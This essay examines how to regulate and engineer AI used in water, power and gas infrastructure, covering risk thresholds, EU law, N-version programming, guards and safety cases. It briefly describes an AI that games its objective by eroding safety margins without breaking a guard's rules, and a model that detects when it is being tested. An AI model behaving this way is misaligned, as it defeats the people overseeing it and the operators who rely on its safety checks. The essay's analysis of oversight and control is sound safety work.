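Hurricane forecasting is one of the most favourable tests of this rule. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its operations in June 2025. In 2026 it added one from Google DeepMind to some of the tools that combine several models into one forecast, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Older models either solve equations for the movement and heat of the atmosphere or rely on statistics from past storms. The AI model learns much more complicated patterns from far more data. In a paper DeepMind published in *Nature* in August, the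 model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which could give a town an extra day to evacuate a hospital.

Hurricane Isaias made landfall near Destin, Florida, in early October 2026. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models at first predicted a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Average accuracy over many storms is much better evidence than a single storm, which proves little because any model will sometimes outperform the others.

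An average can still mislead. Suppose an old model misses a storm's position by 100 miles every time, while a new one misses by 60 miles in 99 storms and by 900 miles in the hundredth. The new model's average error is 68 miles, about a third less, but in one storm a city gets no warning. There is no sign that DeepMind's model behaves like this, but Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations division, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next. Human specialists decide which models best fit a given storm and how to blend them. They also look at live aircraft and satellite data on the storm's structure, which Brown says an algorithm does not do. They can therefore use the better model without depending on it completely.

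Much of this would be hard to copy in a control room. The old and new hurricane models forecast the same storm, and within days it is clear which was closer. The old models also keep running, so the comparison continues. When an AI controller runs a pump, nobody sees what the old controller would have done that night. After a few years the old controller may no longer exist, leaving only the present AI controller to compare the next one with.

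### Ten small increases

This is where asking only for an improvement, or for no great deterioration, can go wrong. Suppose a utility's first AI controller has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a serious accident, and the regulator lets each release add up to 10 per cent to the risk of the one before. After ten releases the risk could be

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

times the original, or about one in 3,900 per year. After twenty it could be 6.7 times the original. Every release passed its test, and at no point did anyone decide to accept a risk several times as high.

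A regulator who forbids any increase in risk may still get one, because small increases are hard to detect. Engineers would need to see roughly 1,300 failures of the old version of a system and 1,400 of the new one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent rise in the failure rate, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. That is feasible for frequent errors, such as those in weather forecasts, but serious accidents at utilities are far too rare. If each new version is slightly worse and the tests can't detect it, risk will rise just as it would if the regulator had allowed the increase.

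Ziosi and colleagues find that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models increasingly judge them by marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. But developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises unnoticed because the baseline moves too. Comparisons with competitors can make this worse. If company A releases a model slightly riskier than company B's, B can then cite A's model to justify releasing something riskier still.

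Comparing each AI system with the one it replaces can also miss the risk added by having more systems. If every AI controller is 10 per cent safer than the old one, but three times as many plants run it because it is cheap, the expected number of accidents is 2.7 times as high. The extra plants may be worth having, but somebody still has to assess the total risk, and a rule about marginal risk doesn't make anyone responsible for that.

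Judging risk "overall" can also overlook who bears it. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle under which a risk may be acceptable if it is offset by an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. An AI tool might prevent hundreds of short power cuts across a region but slightly raise the chance that a dam floods one valley. Overall risk could fall, but the people in the valley would bear the new danger while others got most of the benefit.

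Comparison is still the best argument against rejecting a system that would plainly save lives. But a regulator who uses it needs either a fixed baseline or an absolute limit on risk, so that a long series of acceptable changes can't add up to an unacceptable risk.

### Would a tighter limit help?

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan call for strict limits on advanced AI because it could do "poorly predictable, irreversible, large-scale harm", possibly in several countries at once. They compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, governments commonly define how much risk is acceptable, companies must show that their products meet the standard, and inspectors check. AI safety relies mainly on companies' own commitments. They also point out that limits often arrive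 late. The United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams only in 1978, after several had failed, including the Teton Dam two years earlier.

They want AI treated as strictly as other dangerous technologies, which isn't quite a call for a stricter standard. Someone who wanted a tighter limit for AI in infrastructure could argue that people can close a chatbot they distrust, but hardly anyone can refuse the local water supply. Starr found that people accept far less risk when they haven't chosen it.

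Two of these reasons, the scale of the harm and the lack of choice, also apply to software that doesn't use AI. A faulty CrowdStrike file stopped millions of computers without any AI, and households could not opt out of FirstEnergy's alarm software. Both reasons justify strict limits for a waterworks, whatever kind of program controls it.

Thin knowledge is different, because engineers do understand a neural network less well than a valve. But a smaller number is a poor remedy for ignorance. Suppose the limit is one serious accident in 10,000 years, and tests suggest that an AI controller would cause one in 20,000. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the tests missed something important and that the true figure is one in 500. The yearly risk is then

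0.9 × 1/20,000 + 0.1 × 1/500 ≈ 1/4,100,

which is well over the limit. Now suppose the regulator tightens the limit a hundredfold, and the supplier responds with a controller that does a hundred times better in the tests. If the same 10 per cent doubt remains, the risk is still about one in 5,000. The improvement has hardly helped, because nearly all the risk came from the possibility that the tests were wrong. If the supplier instead kept the first controller and found evidence that reduced the doubt from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the risk would fall to about one in 14,000, and the controller would meet the original limit.

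This suggests that regulators should usually require more evidence of safety for AI systems, not a lower accident rate. They could also relax the evidence requirement as experience accumulates, whereas a stricter accident limit for AI might remain long after the reason for it had gone.

A stricter limit that applies only to AI can also lead to more deaths. Imagine 1,000 plants whose conventional controllers each fail dangerously once in 100 years, and an AI controller that would fail once in 300. If the law allows an AI controller only one failure in 1,000 years but doesn't hold conventional ones to that limit, the plants will keep their old controllers and have about ten failures a year instead of three or four. If a shared flaw could make all the AI controllers fail together, the regulator has a reason to treat them differently, but a limit on how many plants may depend on one product would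 address that risk more directly.

### The case that existing rules do most of the work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are less worried. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that it spreads especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

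Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individual people, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, since complex models are hard to test for every condition they will meet. They describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly identifying patients whom doctors were already treating for sepsis.

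Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that most high-risk industries already have strict rules that apply with or without AI. Aviation is their best example. Regulators there have held AI to the existing standards, and companies comply because regulators can penalise them if they don't. Khlaaf and Myers West want the established standards to apply too, but they think companies and governments are abandoning those standards, while Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are enforcing them.

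Whether AI should meet a stricter standard probably depends on the industry. Aviation regulators approve a design before it flies, and a crash leads to a thorough investigation. But New York's utility regulator had to order companies to report where they use AI, which suggests that it did not have a full list. The sepsis tool also weakens the case against a stricter standard, because hospitals were using it before anyone outside the company found out how badly it worked.

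Narayanan and Kapoor explain when existing rules are likely to fail. They contrast transport with social media, where it is very hard to trace a harm to a product and regulators have been slow to act. An AI adviser in a control room could resemble social media, since its mistakes can look like the operator's. They recommend watching how fast companies adopt AI for dangerous tasks. They had seen no rapid adoption when they wrote, and their argument depends on that remaining true. A few months after the essay appeared, AI agents were controlling part of the gas plant at Fadhili, but with the plant's existing safety functions still in place. This is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a cautious industry to behave.

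### Limited, justified and open to revision

A number can't settle who should bear a risk or when to reconsider it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, October 2026) tries to cover both. It starts from the claim that nobody can fully align an autonomous robot with human values, so the robot will sometimes do things people do not want. It argues that, even after designers have done their best, the remaining risk is acceptable only if it meets three conditions.

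1. It is limited. There are credible bounds on the harm, taking into account how likely and severe it is, how many people it could affect and how vulnerable they are, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Several small risks that add up to a large one count as large.
2. It is justified. Someone can publicly defend the decision to tolerate it, including who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation.
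3. The judgement is open to revision. People can reassess the risk when conditions change.

Van Lier and colleagues use a playground as their running example. Designers can't stop children from falling, but they can limit the height of the fall and put something soft underneath. A playground that was once acceptable can become dangerous, and van Lier and colleagues mention children who burned themselves on equipment as summers grew hotter.

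They do not expect to predict everything a robot will do. They argue that people live safely with dogs and horses without foreseeing each movement, because people know roughly what the animal can and can't do. Engineers should aim for the same kind of knowledge about robots. Society should then introduce such machines step by step, as a social experiment that it can adapt or stop.

Van Lier and colleagues write about robots that keep learning new skills, but their conditions suit infrastructure fairly well. Applying them would reveal the moving baseline, since ten small increases in risk add up to a large one. It would also give the people in the valley below the dam grounds to object even if the region as a whole became safer.

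Two parts of the proposal are harder to apply. Van Lier and colleagues write that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Read strictly, that would rule out large dams and nuclear reactors, which societies accept because engineers have made disasters very unlikely. The idea of a social experiment also assumes that somebody can stop the experiment. A utility that can no longer run its grid by hand can reassess the risk, but it has few ways to act on what it finds. The third condition therefore places demands on the utility's equipment and staff as well as its paperwork.

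### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, comes closest to a special standard for AI in infrastructure. It places extra obligations on uses it classifies as high-risk. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, these include the use of AI as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, because its failure may endanger people "at large scale" and disrupt ordinary life.

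The important term is "safety component", which the recital uses for systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. The European Commission's example is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald has studied the Commission's draft guidelines, and its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes entry to the category as a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

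An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), made the definition of a safety component more precise. Its recitals explain that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only to assist users, improve performance or automate a task. Lawmakers thought the old definition was unclear and could cover systems that were not dangerous enough to justify the regulatory burden.

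That is a fair concern about a program that schedules meter readings, for example. But on this account, whether a system has a safety function depends on what the provider says it is for, not on what happens if it fails. If a European gas plant installed agents like those at Fadhili, their supplier could say that their purpose is to save steam and electricity. A tool like GridOptions helps keep power lines from overloading, which sounds like a safety function, but its supplier could also describe it as assistance for operators. An AI system that watches for dangerous water pressure would probably have to meet stricter rules than one that runs the pumps, although a mistake by the second could do just as much damage. Other laws on water and energy would still apply to the pumps, but the AI Act would add little protection.

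For systems inside the category, Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is "judged to be acceptable". Van Lier and colleagues observe that the Act does not fully determine how to reach that judgement. A provider could use an existing engineering limit, a comparison with the old system or something else. The Act therefore leaves the company selling the system to decide most of what counts as safe enough, at least until technical standards fill the gap.

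These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, partly because work on the standards was delayed. The amending regulation entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Obligations for critical infrastructure and some other uses now start on December 2, 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028.

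Systems that reach the market before those dates may avoid the new obligations for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model, it can keep selling that model without meeting the obligations as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, all of them apply. This spares companies from redoing finished products, but it also gives suppliers a reason to leave an old controller unchanged even when a redesign would make it safer.

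### Guidance, reports and numbers

American utilities have had guidance on AI but few binding rules. In December 2025, CISA and Australia's cyber security agency published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with other American agencies and partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Under the guidance, operators should learn how AI can fail, check that each use is worth its risks, set up testing and clear responsibility, and make sure people can oversee the system and step in. It advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance is not binding, but after an accident a court or regulator might well ask why a utility had ignored it.

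New York's order is binding, but it covers one state and requires only reports, which were due in mid-November. The regulator could learn from them where a limit might be useful, but they do not set one.

The AI Act's rule on residual risk, the December guidance and the New York order all lack a maximum failure rate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to apply thresholds of acceptable risk with a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out the margin, and that their thresholds mostly describe what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause a given amount of harm.

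Numerical limits can still apply to AI through the rules for a particular industry. An AI system whose failure could crash an airliner, for example, would have to meet the usual limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of such a failure per flight hour. The closest regulators have come to a number for AI itself is in road transport. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The figure is fixed, but it is based on accident data for the existing vehicles that automated ones would replace. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to a comparable level of safety.

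The limit is also testable. By the rule of three, it takes about 30 million hours without a death to show that a vehicle meets it. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would drive that many hours in 300 days. If a country with 50 grid control rooms applied the same limit to an AI system running day and night in all of them, collecting the same evidence would take about 68 years.

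## How can infrastructure be built to withstand errors that cannot be ruled out?

A utility that can't wait 68 years for evidence has to assume that its AI will sometimes make dangerous mistakes, and arrange the rest of the plant so that those mistakes do little harm. Engineers have long done this with boilers, ships and reactors, whose parts they could not fully trust. Most of their methods do not depend on how the untrusted part works, so a utility can also use them with AI.

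### An AI that sets pump pressures

Hansson describes four principles of safe design that engineers use in many fields. They remove hazards where they can, add safety margins, make systems shut themselves down when something goes wrong, and use several independent barriers to prevent accidents.

Suppose a water company wants to save electricity by having an AI system set the pressure at its pumping stations. Too much pressure bursts pipes, while too little leaves homes at the top of the town without water and can let dirty groundwater in through leaks.

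The first step is to remove the hazard. Hansson notes that engineers prefer fireproof material to cooling flammable material, since cooling can fail. The water company could likewise install pumps too weak to overload its pipes at any setting, and keep the AI disconnected from the chlorine dosing equipment. Like foam rubber on scissors, this protection makes the system less useful, since pumps that weak might not deliver enough water to fight a large fire.

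A safety margin leaves room for error. With a safety factor of 2, a bridge can carry twice the greatest load that engineers expect on it. The water company could use pipes that withstand 12 bar and cap the AI's pressure setting at 6 bar. The margin then covers a misread gauge or a weak joint without anyone having to predict which will occur. Strong pipes don't help when the pressure is too low, so the company also needs a different kind of margin, such as a water tower that holds a day's supply.

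Automatic shutdown works even if nobody notices the problem. Hansson's examples are the valve that lets steam out of an overheated boiler and the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver falls asleep. In the water network, a spring-loaded valve could open at 8 bar whatever the AI had ordered. The valve would need regular testing, because one that has not moved for ten years may be stuck.

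Infrastructure can have a series of barriers, each limiting the harm if earlier ones fail. In a water network, a program could reject unsafe settings, a spring-loaded valve could relieve the pressure if the program failed, and closing valves between districts could confine the damage from a burst pipe. As a last resort, tankers would bring water to anyone still without it. These barriers help most if they don't share a weakness. If the program and the operators' alarm rely on the same broken gauge, that one fault disables both, but the spring-loaded valve works without a gauge or electricity.

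### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

A convincing calculation can make the last safety barrier look like a waste of money. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a plan for an unsinkable ship. Analysts find the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. That money could save far more people elsewhere, so the analysts advise leaving the lifeboats out.

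Hansson thinks a good engineer should refuse to leave lifeboats off a ship that has been calculated to be unsinkable, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster. The builders of the *Titanic* divided its hull into sixteen compartments, and the ship could stay afloat with four of them flooded. People believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

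Such a doubt can greatly reduce the expected cost of each life saved. Suppose, using invented figures, that the lifeboats cost $3 million and would save 3,000 people if the ship sank, and that analysts put the chance of sinking at one in a million over the ship's life. The lifeboats would then save 0.003 lives on average, at a cost of $1 billion per life. Now suppose there is a one in 100 chance that the analysts have made a serious mistake, in which case the true chance of sinking is one in 100. The lifeboats would then save about 0.3 lives on average, at roughly $10 million per life, which is close to the value that American regulators place on preventing a death.

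The possibility that analysts have missed a danger is a stronger reason to carry a first set of lifeboats than a second or third. The first set protects against every cause of sinking that the analysts overlooked, provided the ship goes down slowly enough, while a second set helps only if the first fails. Extra barriers therefore bring less and less benefit, particularly when they resemble the ones already there. The argument is strongest for a last barrier that is fairly cheap and works differently from the others. The water company, for example, might keep hand-operated valves even if analysts are confident that nobody will ever need them.

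### When stopping is dangerous

Automatic shutdown works only if there is a safe state to shut down into. Railways usually have one. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a Swedish system in which two different programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red and the trains stopped. But stopping is not always safe, for example when a train is on fire in a tunnel.

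The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings. If they disagreed by too much for too long, that control system disconnected itself. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so this was safe only because the designers had made sure that the crew could still fly and land with backup procedures.

If a hospital's power supply fails, batteries have to keep the ventilators running until a generator starts, and the generator can run only as long as it has fuel. In a town's water network, switching off the pumps might be harmless for a few hours while the tower empties, but then the pressure would fall. A better safe state would be to have a simple controller hold every pump at a fixed pressure. This would waste some electricity, but the town would have water. For systems that people depend on continuously, engineers usually have to build and maintain the safe state, often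 at considerable expense.

### Twenty-seven programs

Another way to survive a faulty program is to have several programs do the same job and act on the result that most of them produce. Like an airliner's backup parts, the programs give their full benefit only if they fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

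The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on only about 127 inputs.

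The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. For example, the program sometimes had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. About half of the faults occurred in two or more versions, and the shared faults appeared in versions from both universities.

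Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, mentions the objection that the programmers were students, not professionals. Bishop adds that the launch problem is structured so that many errors appear only on certain inputs, where several versions can fail together, so it may have been close to a worst case. But later experiments with other problems also found shared failures. In one run by NASA, voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate only fourfold, and in another, with better programs, about thirteenfold.

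Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli, who calculated that testing very reliable software could take thousands of years, point out that engineers can't establish by testing whether that prediction holds. Suppose three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. Even if the true rate were once in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times as high, a year of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

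### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents based on 23 models. The agents wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed all 200 tests. When these 48 were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

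Using agents from different companies helped less than one might hope. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, but a much smaller circle can contain the points if they form a long, thin triangle.

Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173, and another 500 tests would almost certainly have exposed it. When a group did fail, it typically failed on more than 400 inputs, because at least two of its members shared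 a mistake.

Two programs can be safer than three if the system has a safe state in which it can stop. A system with three programs can outvote a faulty one and keep working. A system with two can only detect that their outputs differ, but if it then stops safely, one correct program is enough to prevent an accident. Bishop compares the two arrangements on the pessimistic assumption that all faulty programs make the same mistake.

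| Chance that each program is free of faults | Chance that three programs outvote any fault | Chance that two programs are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 84% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The drawback of using a pair is that it causes more stoppages. The pair also needs programs that should give the same answer, and Bishop notes that this is not always the case. If two trains approach a junction, for example, a program may correctly stop either of them. Two good AI systems would probably produce different pump schedules every day, so a disagreement between them would be weak evidence that either schedule was dangerous.

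### A checker that is simpler than the AI

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) propose placing a guard around the AI. This is a simpler component, which engineers can understand thoroughly, that checks the AI's behaviour and steps in if necessary. A guard works best when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the cheapest schedule for forty pumps is hard, but checking that the pressure stays between 2 and 6 bar takes a few lines of code.

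The guard does not need to know how the AI reached its decision. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the guard's job to monitoring an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate. Operators monitor a reactor core similarly, with a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity.

Suppose the AI chooses a dangerous setting once in 1,000 hours, and the guard misses one dangerous setting in 1,000. A dangerous setting would then reach the pumps about once in a million hours. To show that the AI alone was this reliable, engineers would need to run it for 3 million hours without a failure. But they can show that the guard misses fewer than one in 1,000 if it blocks all 3,000 dangerous settings in a test, which might take an afternoon on a simulator. The calculation is wrong if the same conditions cause both to fail, so the guard should have its own gauges.

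Some systems are much harder to guard than a pump. In their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car, whose guard may itself need AI to recognise vehicles on the road. They suggest protecting such a guard with further, simpler ones. A tool that recommends switching plans for a power grid falls between the pump and the car. Conventional software can calculate whether a plan would overload a line, but it can't easily check whether a repair crew is still working on that line if the only record is a sentence in a log.

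A guard can also enforce the wrong rule. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements or to the assumptions engineers made when writing them. In the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS could push the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. Its designers had not properly accounted for this one sensor being wrong, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

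The water company could make a similar mistake. If firefighters open several hydrants, the pressure drops sharply. A guard designed to stop the pumps when low pressure suggests a faulty AI would cut off the water during a fire. One that switches to the simple fixed-pressure controller would do much less harm.

An AI can also cause trouble without breaking the guard's rules. If its aim is to save electricity, it may learn to hold the pressure at 2.01 bar all day, which uses up the safety margin, or switch the pumps on and off so often that they wear out. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its designers intended, as this AI would by saving electricity. Engineers therefore still need to study its behaviour over months, and improving the AI remains worthwhile. Bloomfield and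 Rushby accept that most systems will have to rely partly on the guard and partly on the AI, but they would rely on the AI as little as possible.

### Putting the argument in writing

Somebody has to decide whether all these measures together are enough. In several industries, companies do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

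The water company's main claim might be that the AI will cause a dangerous loss of pressure less than once in 1,000 years. The company would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the guard detects low pressure, that the fixed-pressure controller then takes over, and that the tower holds enough water to maintain supply during the switch. Each smaller claim would need its own evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it.

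Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to state how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that judgement. They consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. They propose writing doubts into the case as claims of their own, such as "both gauges may freeze at the same time". The company must then either refute each doubt or openly accept the risk that remains. The method takes expert time, can produce documents so long that few people read them, and can't reveal problems that nobody has thought of.

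### Do AI developers' safety cases deserve the name?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has published outlines of such cases for advanced AI. Feakins and colleagues argue that this work uses the name and prestige of safety cases but omits much of the method.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI developers make safety cases too late. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI developers' cases, they find, mostly concern the decision to release a finished model, and rest largely on tests that failed to find dangerous behaviour. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that firing birds into it is only one of the checks. They also criticise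 one outline for claiming that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and giving evidence without explaining how it supports the claim.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they criticise do not ignore these issues completely. One of the founding papers suggests adapting its method to decisions about whether to continue training, and a later one discusses steps during development. They also credit this research with rigorous ways of evaluating models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases themselves. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because building a case makes people reason worse. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks from the start. They admit that a bad one can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already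 made.

Feakins and colleagues are right that a test on a finished model is weak evidence by itself, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. But a safety case concerns a particular use, and the developer of a general-purpose model, unlike an engine maker, doesn't know whether a customer will use the product to write poems or to run pumps. Khlaaf argues that without defined operating conditions, the risks of such a model are too numerous to assess.

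A water company knows its operating conditions, so it can specify the range of demand, weather and equipment for which its safety case holds, and require the AI to hand over control outside that range. This puts it in a better position than the developer to write a traditional safety case, even if it understands the model less well. It would still need information from the developer, such as when the model will change and how it fails.

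### Keeping a way back

Pendleton and colleagues, in their Carnegie paper, want governments and companies to start managing AI in infrastructure now, using established methods for introducing risky technology. They expect AI to become so deeply embedded that fixing problems or reversing course later will be difficult and prohibitively expensive. They also think the AI investment boom is strong enough to bear the cost of making infrastructure more resilient.

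The argument about timing is persuasive. Keeping an old control panel that still works costs little, but rebuilding one after its manufacturer has closed and its operators have retired costs a great deal. Acting early also means knowing less, so some of today's precautions will turn out to be unnecessary. That is a good reason to start with measures that keep options open, such as manual controls and contracts that let a utility change suppliers. The argument about money is weaker, because the boom is enriching AI companies and their suppliers, while a water company would probably have to charge its customers for a spare control panel.

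Staff also need practice working without AI. If the water company ran its network without AI for one day a month, it would lose about 3 per cent of the electricity savings, and its operators would get twelve days of practice a year. Those days would be slightly more dangerous than the rest if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, but the town would have people who could run the pumps during a long AI failure.

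A supplier can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages, which might have spared most of the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty file stopped. If 10 utilities out of 1,000 receive a new model first, a flaw that appears at once can stop only those 10. A flaw that appears only in an ice storm would pass a summer trial, so for some updates the trial would have to last a year. But if the update fixes a security weakness, the other 990 utilities would stay exposed to attackers for that year.

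Preparing for foreseeable disasters can also conflict with preparing for surprises. Bloomfield and Rushby note that varied equipment and spare resources help a system survive events nobody planned for, but may make it more expensive and less suited to the events people did plan for. A water company with three makes of pump is less likely to lose them all to one flaw, but its engineers have to learn the faults of each make and stock parts for all three.
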